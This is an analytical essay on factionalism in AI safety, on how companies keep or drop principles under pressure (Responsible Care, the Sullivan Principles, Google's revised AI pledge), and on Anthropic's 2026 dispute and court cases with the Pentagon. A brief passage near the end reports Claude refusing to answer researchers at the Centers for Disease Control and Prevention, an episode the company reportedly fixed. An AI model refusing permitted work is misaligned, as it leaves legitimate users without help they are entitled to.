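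When people want to show that they share their group's values, they can push a rule in one direction without any new evidence. Suppose five reviewers privately favour 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40 days of testing, an average of 30. If those below the average move up to it to avoid looking lax, the average rises to 33. If those below the new average do the same, it rises to 34.8. At a company that prides itself on speed, the same process would shorten the testing.

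In a 2002 study by Matthew Hornsey and colleagues, Australians accepted criticism of their country more readily from another Australian than from a foreigner, even when the words were the same. In follow-up work, much of the difference depended on whether listeners thought the critic cared about the group. People evidently use a critic's loyalty to judge the criticism. An insider can therefore make her criticism easier to accept by showing that she belongs, which an outside evaluator with the same evidence can't do.

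### Effective altruism as a question or an ideology

Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to look for the best ways of doing good, supplied much of the early money and staff for AI safety. Its members saw the danger of it becoming a group identity early on. In 2014 Helen Toner, later one of OpenAI's directors, argued that effective altruism is a question and not an ideology. She said that feminists and secularists share an answer, while effective altruists share only the question of how to do the most good with what they have. She described the causes they recommend as their current best guesses, and worried that people who called themselves "effective altruists" would find it harder to give them up.

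James Fodor replied in 2019 that effective altruism is an ideology as well as a question. He argued that its members tend to share assumptions about which problems matter, which methods are rigorous and whose expertise to consult. For instance, they favour quantified estimates and methods from economics and analytic philosophy, and give less attention to approaches that start from political power. Fodor did not think it was shameful to have an ideology, but he objected that people who believe they are only asking a question will not notice how they have narrowed the possible answers.

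Fodor was right in the descriptive sense of "ideology" he was using, because nobody can compare malaria nets with AI research without beliefs about what counts as good. Toner's claim makes more sense as a rule of conduct, and one can check whether members follow it. The movement shifted its priorities a great deal, from a strong emphasis on global poverty towards AI, which a group defending a fixed answer would be unlikely to do. But it used the methods Fodor described to make that shift, so the history doesn't refute him.

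An AI company can turn a principle into a group identity when its employees say "we're the people who take safety seriously". Employees who see themselves this way may take a colleague's proposal for a cheaper test as an insult, even though the phrase sounds open-minded.

### Ethics researchers and safety researchers

The two research camps that Stix and Maas hoped to bring together are usually called AI ethics, which studies present harms, and AI safety, which studies how to control more capable systems. Their quarrel became prominent in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The letter drew more than 30,000 signatures, but also criticism from researchers who thought it distracted people from harm AI companies were already doing.

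Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how much AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on ethics or safety from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 45% of the selected papers were purely about safety, 46% purely about ethics, and 9.5% a mixture. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same camp. 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the camps. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 200 best-connected authors from the network, the share of same-camp collaborations rose to 89.7%.

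The 83.1% figure appears to leave out the collaborations of authors whose work matched both sets of keywords, who are the people one would expect to link the camps. They make up 51% of the authors with two or more papers in the same dataset. The paper also gives same-camp rates of 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers, and these produce exactly 83.1% overall if one counts only collaborations between authors who each belong to only one camp. Those authors are still separated, because only about half of their collaborations would have stayed within a camp if they had chosen partners at random.

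The network also can't show why people stay apart. Roytburg and Miller describe two arguments behind the split. Ethics researchers say that speculation about extinction takes money and attention from people whom AI is harming now. Safety researchers and engineers answer that a demand for "justice" often gives them nothing they can build. Both arguments are about priorities and methods, and people can make either one without thinking badly of the other side.

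*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024), an essay first posted in December 2023, warns against turning differences over AI into camps. It borrows the idea of "sorting" from political science. When people's opinions on many questions line up with one group label, opponents find it easier to stereotype them, and fewer people remain who can explain one side to the other. The essay describes common ground that the labels hide, including distrust of companies' promises and support for many of the same regulations. It also takes the disagreements seriously. People who expect uncontrollable AI will allocate a research budget differently from people who consider it close to impossible, even if the two groups are on good terms.

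Bristow and colleagues were probably right that the two-camp picture was false, and the large mixed group in the network data supports them. But a false picture can still affect behaviour, since a young researcher who believes there are two camps may choose her co-authors accordingly.

### What the factions mean by "safety"

The word "safety" makes it easier for people to sort into factions, because each faction can think that only it is sincere about safety. Bristow and colleagues object to reserving the word for extinction, since a person arrested because of a biased system has a safety problem too. The British and American governments added another meaning when they renamed their AI safety institutes.

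People who socialize together can still disagree about what to do about AI. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) describes a gathering in a park between the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI. Skye Gunasekaran, who studies how AI agents work together, called safety "an engineering problem" and wanted better cybersecurity, though she also supported international cooperation to slow the race. Elliot Callender, who had protested outside OpenAI for more than a month, wanted advanced AI development to stop completely. Matthew Khoriaty wanted heavy regulation and liability, with the law treating AI companies like people who keep dangerous animals.

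Suppose a company releases a model that no outsider can steal or misuse. Gunasekaran might regard this as progress. Khoriaty would ask who pays if the model causes damage, and Callender would say the company should not have built it. An ethics researcher might ask whether the model rejects qualified job applicants. All of them could truthfully say they support AI safety. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) therefore describes a range of competing voices instead of two sides.

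A shared opponent can hide these differences. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organized *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The signatories include Nate Soares, whose institute wants companies to stop building superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, the founder of a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. Ethicists and open-source advocates signed too, as Constantin notes in *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026). This range is good evidence that distrust of Anthropic crosses factions, but Soares and Verdon could hardly agree on what a safe AI company would do next.

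### Anthropic's race to the top

Anthropic's leaders defend their position in the industry partly by appealing to a "race to the top", which Dario Amodei describes as setting an example that other companies feel pressure to follow. If a company gains a better reputation by adopting a good practice, employees and customers of other companies will ask why those companies don't do the same. Once rivals copy the practice, the first company loses its advantage and has to find another improvement. In a 2024 interview, Amodei said the aim was to arrange things so that every company could be "the good guy", rather than to make Anthropic the good guy. His example was research into the internal workings of models, which Anthropic pursued before it had any clear commercial use and which other companies later took up.

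There is some evidence that competition spreads safety commitments among AI companies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks within about eight months of Anthropic's first one in 2023, although governments were also asking for such documents. Altman also matched Amodei's pledge on outside evaluators, but OpenAI then gave its assessors narrower terms, so the practice spread more slowly than the pledge.

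Critics worry that companies can earn a reputation for safety without doing the work. Suppose a serious outside test costs a company $10 million and earns it $6 million in goodwill from customers and recruits, while an impressive announcement without the test costs $100,000 and earns $5 million. The company would lose $4 million on the test and gain $4.9 million from the announcement. If evaluators could expose empty announcements, so that these earned nothing while a real test earned $12 million, the company would gain $2 million from the test. Competition for reputation therefore improves safety only to the extent that outsiders can tell real tests from empty announcements.

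The idea also encourages people to rank companies morally. If everyone is supposed to follow the careful company, its success can begin to look like a safety measure. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, describes the danger as "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that Anthropic told investors about a "virtuous cycle" in which each Claude model helps to build the next. Anthropic's leaders have also warned that this process could escape human control. Those two positions are consistent if a careful company makes the outcome safer by leading. The people best placed to test that large assumption work for the company and own its shares.

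A staff member who questions the assumption then seems to be helping a less careful rival. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a dispute among safety advocates over whether to persuade developers to stop advancing or to keep the most responsible ones ahead. Under the second strategy, even accurate public criticism of the leader has a drawback.

The first strategy can also produce a ranking. The blogger Scott Alexander coined the name SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", to describe the view that companies must stop even if their rivals don't, and that their employees should quit, including those who work on safety. He supports a global pause but thinks this approach would leave the companies with fewer careful people if the pause never came. Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, answers that anyone building something that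 might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. He also doubts that advocates have agreed to pursue SURA alone, and thinks the practical differences are smaller than they look.

Mowshowitz's demand for a reason is a legitimate moral argument, and a safety researcher at a laboratory can try to meet it by describing what her work prevents. The demand becomes a test of loyalty when people stop listening to her reason because they have already judged her standing by where she works.

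### How partisan AI safety has become

Ordinary Republicans and Democrats worry about AI to a similar degree. In a Pew Research Center survey in 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats said they were more concerned than excited about its growing use. They differed more on whether they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. About 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats had at least some trust, at a time when Republicans controlled the government. In late 2026, Rodriguez wrote in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that two-thirds of Americans "across the political spectrum" thought AI was moving too fast, but she gives no figures by party.

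Agreement among voters can disappear once party leaders take sides. In a 2003 experiment, Geoffrey Cohen showed students either a generous or a strict welfare policy and told some of them which party supported it. Liberal students backed the strict policy if they thought Democrats did, and conservative students backed the generous one if they thought Republicans did. They believed they had judged the policy on its merits. John Bullock found in 2011 that people rely less on party labels when they have a good description of the policy, and that its content then affects their opinions at least as much as the label does. Most AI policies are unfamiliar and hard to describe in a sentence, so party labels may matter more for them than for welfare.

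Trump's order against "woke AI", the power of technology billionaires and data centres' electricity use could each tie AI safety to one party. Whether federal law should override state AI laws was a less partisan question at first. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (Michigan Public, June 2026) still reported a bipartisan consensus that Congress should set more rules.

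The November 2026 midterms tested whether that consensus could survive a campaign. Two networks of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI policy. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports their results, and *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes their aims.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
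|---|---|---|
| Policy | Stronger safeguards | Light regulation, with one national rulebook overriding state laws |
| Prominent backers | Anthropic, Dario Amodei | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg Brockman of OpenAI |
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates elected | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races undecided when reported |
| Party arms | One for each party | One for each party |

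Public First supported candidates from both parties rather than treating safety as a Democratic cause, and Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026) mentions a third, bipartisan committee tied to it. The winners Public First supported included Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, Democrats who had written state AI laws in California and Colorado, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah. But several of its Republicans lost, and it did better with Democrats, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. A reader who saw only the list of winners might conclude that safety had become a Democratic issue and that voters had rewarded it.

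Neither conclusion follows, because Democrats won almost everywhere. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, wrote the morning after the election that they might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. Suppose a Democrat in a close district would get 49% of the vote in an ordinary year, a national swing adds four points, and advertisements about AI add half a point. She wins with 53.5%, but would have won with 53% without the advertisements. Isolating the effect of the money would require comparing her with similar Democrats in similar districts who received none.

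Leading the Future's better record is no stronger as evidence, because the group backed many candidates in safe seats, where it could win nearly every race without persuading anyone. Some of its winners also don't share its views. It spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then publicly supported state AI regulation.

Polls give very different impressions of how much AI mattered to voters. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports a New York Times/Siena poll in which fewer than 0.5% of voters, answering in their own words, named AI or data centres as their most important issue. Hiscott and Hendrycks cite another poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. These results are compatible, because a voter can care most about food prices and still consider AI a major factor. Many voters were also thinking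 about data centres, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over them with helping Democrats in key races. A vote against a data centre because of electricity bills does not express a view on testing models for biological weapons.

A party primary is a better test because a national swing between the parties can't decide it. In the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat, Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, who had helped write New York's AI law, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but to a Democrat who also campaigned on AI safety. The spending may have changed who won the seat but not the winner's position on AI.

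The clearest signs of partisan sorting came from politicians and advocates. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler quote Representative Greg Casar, who leads the House progressives, on protecting Americans from "AI billionaires". The Future of Life Institute responded to the results with a statement headed "The pro-human movement is winning" (Kleinman, *Statement*, 2026), a name that casts the movement's opponents as anti-human. A Republican who favours mandatory testing might hesitate to join a movement that celebrates his party's defeat. AI safety was not a partisan issue among voters in 2025, and the midterms don't show that it became one, but Democratic politicians now have a stronger reason to claim it for their party.

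### What group loyalty is good for

If nobody identifies with a principle, people may abandon it the first time it requires a sacrifice. Luttrell and Togans note that people with moralized attitudes take more political action. Moral conviction also helps people resist group pressure. In 2012, Nicholas Aramovich, Brad Lytle and Linda Skitka placed students who opposed torture in what looked like a group discussion where most people supported it. Students with stronger moral convictions about torture yielded less to the majority.

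Attachment to a group can also make people more willing to challenge its norms. Dominic Packer and Alison Chasteen found in 2010 that students who identified strongly with their university were more willing to dissent from one of its norms when they thought about how that norm harmed the group. A loyal employee may therefore object when her company misreads its own safety rule, while a colleague who cares less may look for another job.

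The AI field has examples of both persistence and dissent. Khoriaty turned down a software job at Amazon paying nearly $200,000 a year and took a safety fellowship for about a third of that. NDTV Profit reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, withdrew a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future after his own employees strongly objected. Khoriaty and the employees who objected probably regarded safety as more than just another company policy.

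Conviction makes people harder to persuade, so it protects bad principles as well as good ones. It is safest when people attach it to a practice that exposes mistakes, such as publishing failed tests. An engineer who is proud of finding faults can keep her standing when she reports that a favourite safeguard doesn't work.

### Testing the remedies

Moral reframing means arguing for a policy by appealing to the values of the people one wants to persuade. In experiments published in 2015, Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer found that conservatives supported same-sex marriage more after reading that gay couples were proud and patriotic Americans than after reading an argument about fairness. Few people do this unprompted. When the researchers asked liberals to write an argument that would persuade conservatives, only 9% appealed to conservative values.

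The participants read one message and answered immediately, with no opponent replying, so the effect in a real campaign is probably smaller. A frame that attracts one group can also put off another, as the Zika experiment shows. If a company justifies a testing rule as a way to beat China, it may win over a defence official but lose the support of a researcher who wants to cooperate with Chinese laboratories. A later reader could also infer that the rule can be set aside whenever testing would slow the effort to beat China. Speakers can adapt their reasons to an audience, but the published text should justify the rule only by the harm that all the named parties want to prevent.

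Sponsors from more than one party help, but one experiment suggests that their effect depends on whether each party is divided. In 2014 Toby Bolsen, James Druckman and Fay Lomax Cook told participants that an energy law had the support of one party, of both parties, or of some members of each. People followed their party when it alone supported the law. They did so less when told that some members of each party supported it, but being told that both parties supported it did not have the same effect. This may be because people can't use the law to tell the parties apart when each party is divided over it.

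That evidence suggests that a bill sponsored by members of both parties, such as the FRONTIER Act from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, is less likely to become part of a party's identity than a bill identified with one party. Giving money to candidates in both parties is a weaker remedy, since a voter may see only the advertisements for her own side. The Senate's rules also create some incentive to seek support from both parties. Most bills need 60 votes there, so even with 56 seats Democrats would need four Republican votes.

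Asking people to state what would change their minds works only if evidence could change them, and for experts on AI risk it often could. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. It compared optimistic with pessimistic arguments about existential risk and found that 82% of the pairs contradicted each other. The speakers differed mainly over causes and forecasts. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both consider human extinction unacceptable but disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Disagreements about values and definitions played a larger part in the arguments about AI companionship.

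The guests on one podcast may not be typical, and the models had to infer many premises that speakers left unstated. Knowing the source of a disagreement also doesn't end it. Koçak and colleagues note that months of structured discussion between experts in an earlier project produced little agreement. But stating a condition in advance can give people permission to change their minds later. If a company writes "we will drop this test if it misses two of the next five models that we have deliberately made dangerous", a reviewer can report the second miss as an application of the principle instead of an attack on it.

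The last remedy is to judge conduct without knowing who did it. Andrew Tomkins, Min Zhang and William Heavlin tested this at a computer science conference in 2017. Each paper went to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who could not. Seeing the names multiplied the odds of a positive recommendation by about 1.6 for well-known authors and by about two for authors from leading companies.

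A company could do the same with safety evidence by removing names before a second reviewer reads it. An outside body could mix one company's test reports with another's. Most questions about a release don't depend on which company is asking, though judging whether a company can be trusted does require knowing its history. Specialists will also sometimes recognize the model even with the names removed.

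The same separation would improve public criticism. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) observes that the signatories of the MisAnthropic Statement accuse Anthropic over its stance and did not test its models. Their verdict on the company invites readers to take sides. Their narrower charges are easier to check. They say that in February Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken bills in California and New York. An Anthropic employee could use documents to confirm or refute either charge without first deciding whether the company is good.

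## Keeping a principle under pressure from customers, competitors and governments

A company can drop a principle because keeping it costs too much, even if it worded the principle well, chose an honest interpreter and welcomed criticism from its staff. The cost is highest when the company is the only one keeping the principle, because the business it turns down goes to a rival.

### The competition problem

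Suppose two companies, A and B, have each promised not to sell AI that selects human targets by itself. If both keep the promise, each makes $60 million a year. If only one drops it, that company wins the military contracts and makes $80 million, while the other loses customers and makes $20 million. If both drop it, they share the contracts but lose other business because of public distrust, and each makes $40 million. The table gives A's profit first, in millions of dollars.

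| | B keeps the promise | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the promise** | 60, 60 | 20, 80 |
| **A drops it** | 80, 20 | 40, 40 |

A makes $20 million more by dropping the promise, whatever B does. The same is true of B, so both drop it and make $40 million each, although both would have preferred the $60 million each that they would have made by keeping it. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

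Now suppose that a regulator fines any company that breaks the promise $30 million.

| | B keeps the promise | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the promise** | 60, 60 | 20, 50 |
| **A drops it** | 50, 20 | 10, 10 |

Keeping the promise is now worth $10 million more to each company than breaking it, whatever the other does. Any fine above $20 million would be enough if the regulator caught every offender, but if it caught only half of them, the fine would have to exceed $40 million. A law that reliably stopped anyone from selling such weapons would make the top left cell the only possible outcome.

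A government can also penalize companies for *keeping* the promise. If the penalty is $30 million, a company that is the only one to keep the promise loses $10 million a year.

Companies can keep some promises without a regulator. If the two companies expect to compete for many years, and each will drop the promise as soon as the other does, a company that breaks it gains an extra $20 million once and loses $20 million in every later year. This works only if each company can see what the other is selling, which gets harder as more companies join the market. Keeping a promise can also attract customers and staff. If that were worth $25 million a year, A would do better to keep the promise even if the other company didn't.

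### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. People who lived away from the plants hardly distinguished one chemical company from another, so careless companies hurt careful ones too. According to the policy researcher Jennifer Nash, trade associations have regulated their members' environmental practices only in industries with this kind of reputation.

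The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched its Responsible Care programme in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The programme had ten guiding principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. Its pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but specified no amount, so a company could have met it by using less office paper. Members graded their own progress once a year. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled anyone for doing badly.

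*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with non-members, using the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file. The data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and line of business.

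Members were larger and better known than non-members, and dirtier for their size and sector. After 1990 they also improved more slowly. That difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, so they were cautious about claiming that the programme did harm. They were more confident that it had not made members improve faster.

The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so most members could truthfully report great progress since joining, and could easily have believed that membership had helped. Only the comparison with non-members shows that membership probably had little to do with it.

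Members may have looked dirtier in the study because they reported their emissions more honestly, and the study did not cover accidents. In 2013, the economists Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran estimated that the programme had reduced accidents at members' plants by roughly two-thirds. It may have worked better against accidents because an explosion is hard to hide and expensive for the plant's owner, whatever the trade association does.

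King and Lenox contrasted the chemical industry with nuclear power. American nuclear operators also inspect one another through an industry institute, but the institute has the backing of a government regulator that can close a plant. The institute has twice given the regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The nuclear industry also had fewer operators and less competition, so the threat of closure may not explain all of its success.

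The chemical association later moved towards outside checks. It told the Duke Chronicle, the student newspaper at Lenox's university, that it had replaced the old codes with a "modernized management system" and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). Members later also had to get outside certification of their management systems. King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox played a direct role in helping the programme achieve its promise, though he has an interest in believing this.

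Certification made it harder for members to claim a management system that existed only on paper, but it did not specify how much pollution they had to cut. An auditor can confirm that a company sets targets and reviews them every year even if the targets are trivial. The audits under the White House accord have the same weakness.

### The Sullivan Principles in South Africa

Leon Sullivan, a Baptist minister from Philadelphia, sat on the board of General Motors, which had factories in South Africa under apartheid. At his first shareholder meeting he spoke against the board's majority and said that American industry was underwriting the system, as Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Sullivan Principles* recounts. Twelve American companies signed his principles on 1 March 1977, the date given by the historian Benjamin Möckel, in *Die Sullivan Principles (1977)*. The text, reprinted in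 Quellen zur Geschichte der Menschenrechte's *The Sullivan Principles* (1977), made six demands:

1. Desegregate eating, comfort and work facilities.
2. Treat all employees fairly and equally.
3. Pay equally for equal or comparable work.
4. Train substantial numbers of Black and other nonwhite workers for supervisory, administrative, clerical and technical jobs.
5. Put more of them into management and supervision.
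6. Improve employees' lives outside work, for example in housing and schooling.

Much of this was specific enough to check, but companies were not asked to oppose apartheid itself. Most of the people eating in a signatory's desegregated canteen still could not vote.

Sullivan kept adding to the list. In a statement kept by the online archive Avoice, he described earlier "amplifications" that had broadened the recognition of unions, given more direction on promotion and required certified reports. Another addition told companies to "work to eliminate laws and customs which impede social and political justice". The Christian Science Monitor's *The Sullivan Principles* dates this addition to 1985, and Boston University's *The Sullivan Principles* dates it to 1984. Layering new requirements onto the old ones made the principles stricter. The addition about laws also changed their purpose, because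 companies that had agreed to run fair workplaces were now supposed to campaign against the host government's laws.

The consulting firm Arthur D. Little rated every signatory each year, and the companies paid between $1,200 and $8,400 towards the programme, depending on their worldwide sales. The top rating was "making good progress" and the lowest was "needs to become more active". A poor rating mattered because investors followed the ratings. As early as 1978, a Harvard committee said that companies staying in South Africa should follow the principles even if this reduced their profits (The Harvard Crimson, *Text of the Corporation Statement*). Campaigners pressed investors to sell shares in companies that refused. In 1985 Ronald Reagan also ordered federal agencies to withhold some export help from larger employers that did not follow similar rules.

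By 1983, two years before Reagan's order, 146 companies had signed. The conservative Heritage Foundation complained that the scheme was no longer really voluntary. Its paper *For U.S. Firms in South Africa, The Threat of Coercive Sullivan Principles* describes companies that spent more than $100,000 on paperwork and then received a failing grade they considered questionable. Anyone worried about free riders can take that complaint as a sign that the rating system had some force.

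Critics on the left thought the principles gave the companies too strong a defence. Multinational Monitor's *The Slippery Sullivan Principles* acknowledged reports of substantial gains for nonwhite workers, but relayed the charge that the code made it respectable to do business in an unjust country.

Sullivan eventually reached a similar conclusion. In May 1985 he announced that he would call on all American companies to leave if apartheid had not ended within two years. In June 1987 he did so, giving them nine months to leave and asking the United States to impose a full trade embargo. He said that the main pillars of apartheid were still standing and that Black South Africans still could not vote. Many of the companies had kept his principles, but the harm he cared about most had continued anyway. If he had not named a date in public, he could easily have found reasons to give the scheme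 another two years.

### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published a set of AI principles, which included four kinds of application it would not pursue. At first it kept to these principles even when that meant giving up possible revenue. Later that year it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit them.

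On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the text.

| Subject | Principles of 2018 | Principles of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Will not pursue weapons, or other technology whose principal purpose is to injure people | No matching clause |
| Surveillance | Will not pursue surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | No matching clause |
| International law and human rights | Will not pursue technology whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles | Will use human oversight and due diligence to align with those principles, user goals and social responsibility |
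| Other harm | Where there is a material risk, will proceed only if benefits substantially outweigh it | Will develop AI where likely benefits substantially outweigh foreseeable risks |

Google's 2018 principles barred it from building a system for aiming missiles, however useful it thought the missiles were. The new version replaced two prohibitions with a broad aim, which lets Google weigh the benefits of such a system against the risks.

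Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI research, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, gave the reasons in a blog post the same day. They described a global competition for AI leadership and said that democracies should lead. They called for companies and governments that share democratic values to work together on AI that protects people and supports national security. They also said that AI had become a general-purpose technology since 2018.

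The argument about democracies has some merit. If an authoritarian state is arming itself with AI, a company that refuses to help its own government's forces may be making war more likely or defeat worse. But that is a case only for supplying particular weapons to particular governments. Google could have written an exception for democratic allies and kept the refusal for everyone else. The argument also does little to explain why Google dropped the clause on surveillance, which prohibited only surveillance that broke accepted norms.

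Competition probably explains more. Amazon and Microsoft were already selling cloud services to the Pentagon, and Google joined them on a large shared contract in 2022, while the old pledge was still in force. Pressure from employees had also weakened. In 2024 Google dismissed dozens of employees after protests over a cloud contract with the Israeli government. In July 2025 Google was one of four American companies to win Pentagon AI contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to Laurie Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*.

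### Anthropic's two limits on military use

Another of those four contracts went to Anthropic. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that allowed them more uses than Anthropic's ordinary customers have. By January 2026 the terms permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described what happened next in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

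In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered similar wording for every AI contract. He met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk, or he might invoke a law to compel it to serve on the grounds that it was essential to national security.

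Amodei refused on 26 February, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. The next afternoon Donald Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. A day later Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, was still sending Amodei contract language and writing that "we are very close here".

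**The government's case** is that elected officials, bound by law, should decide how the armed forces fight, and that a supplier able to forbid a lawful operation has a power that no voter gave it. A Pentagon spokesman also said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). On this view, Anthropic was insisting on limits that already existed in the law and in the department's own intentions.

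Anthropic replied that it accepted the military's authority over military decisions, but that it knew how its own models fail and did not think Claude reliable enough to kill without supervision. It also argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. For example, American agencies have bought phone location records from data brokers without a warrant. A model could combine such records into a file on every resident, and a government lawyer might well call that lawful.

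The meaning of "all lawful uses" can change while its text stays the same, because Congress can change the law and the Pentagon can change its rules. For instance, the requirement for human judgement in the use of autonomous weapons is largely Pentagon policy, which a Secretary can rewrite. A written limit in the contract would survive such a change, which is why Anthropic wanted one and why a government might see it as a private veto.

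Neither side needed to convince the other, because the Pentagon could have bought from another supplier and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. The courts had to decide whether the government could go beyond switching suppliers and punish the refusal.

### Two courts, two answers

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The law behind one of the two designations covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she found no basis for treating Anthropic as one. The company could not alter a deployed model, switch it off or see what the military asked it. Hegseth's two threats also contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as indispensable and the other as dangerous. She concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism. She added that the Pentagon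 remained free to choose its suppliers.

A federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. That designation rests on a 2018 procurement law, which the majority read as requiring no hostile motive. The dissenting judge thought that this law, too, required malice. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority asked only whether the Secretary's judgement was reasonable and resolved ambiguity in his favour. The majority found it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates to it, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

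The two courts read some of the same events differently. The appeals court took Claude's refusal to answer researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as evidence that it might fail in an operation. Lin noted that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The appeals court also relied on a report that Anthropic had objected to a military operation. In Lin's account, an unnamed executive had asked about one, and Amodei then confirmed that the company had no objection. Her reading of the facts is more persuasive, but the appeals court was applying a law that requires much less of the government.

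On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, warning that no company can keep its safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can bring a designation (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had not decided whether to rehear the case, though Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thought it probably would.

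That same day Michael said on television that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him complaining that the company's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and "weapons development". These exclusions are much broader than the two limits in Lin's order. A company's opponents can also reinterpret its principle, and few viewers will check their version against the contract.

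The cost of Anthropic's refusal is hard to establish. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic claims to have lost billions of dollars in business, but no court has assessed the figure. By May the Pentagon had cleared xAI, Google and six other companies for its classified systems. But Harris and Cho report a surge in public use of Claude after the dispute, and in November Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares. The refusal probably cost Anthropic less than the payoff table suggests, because most of its customers were outside the military. A company that depended on the Pentagon for most of its income might not have survived the same decision.

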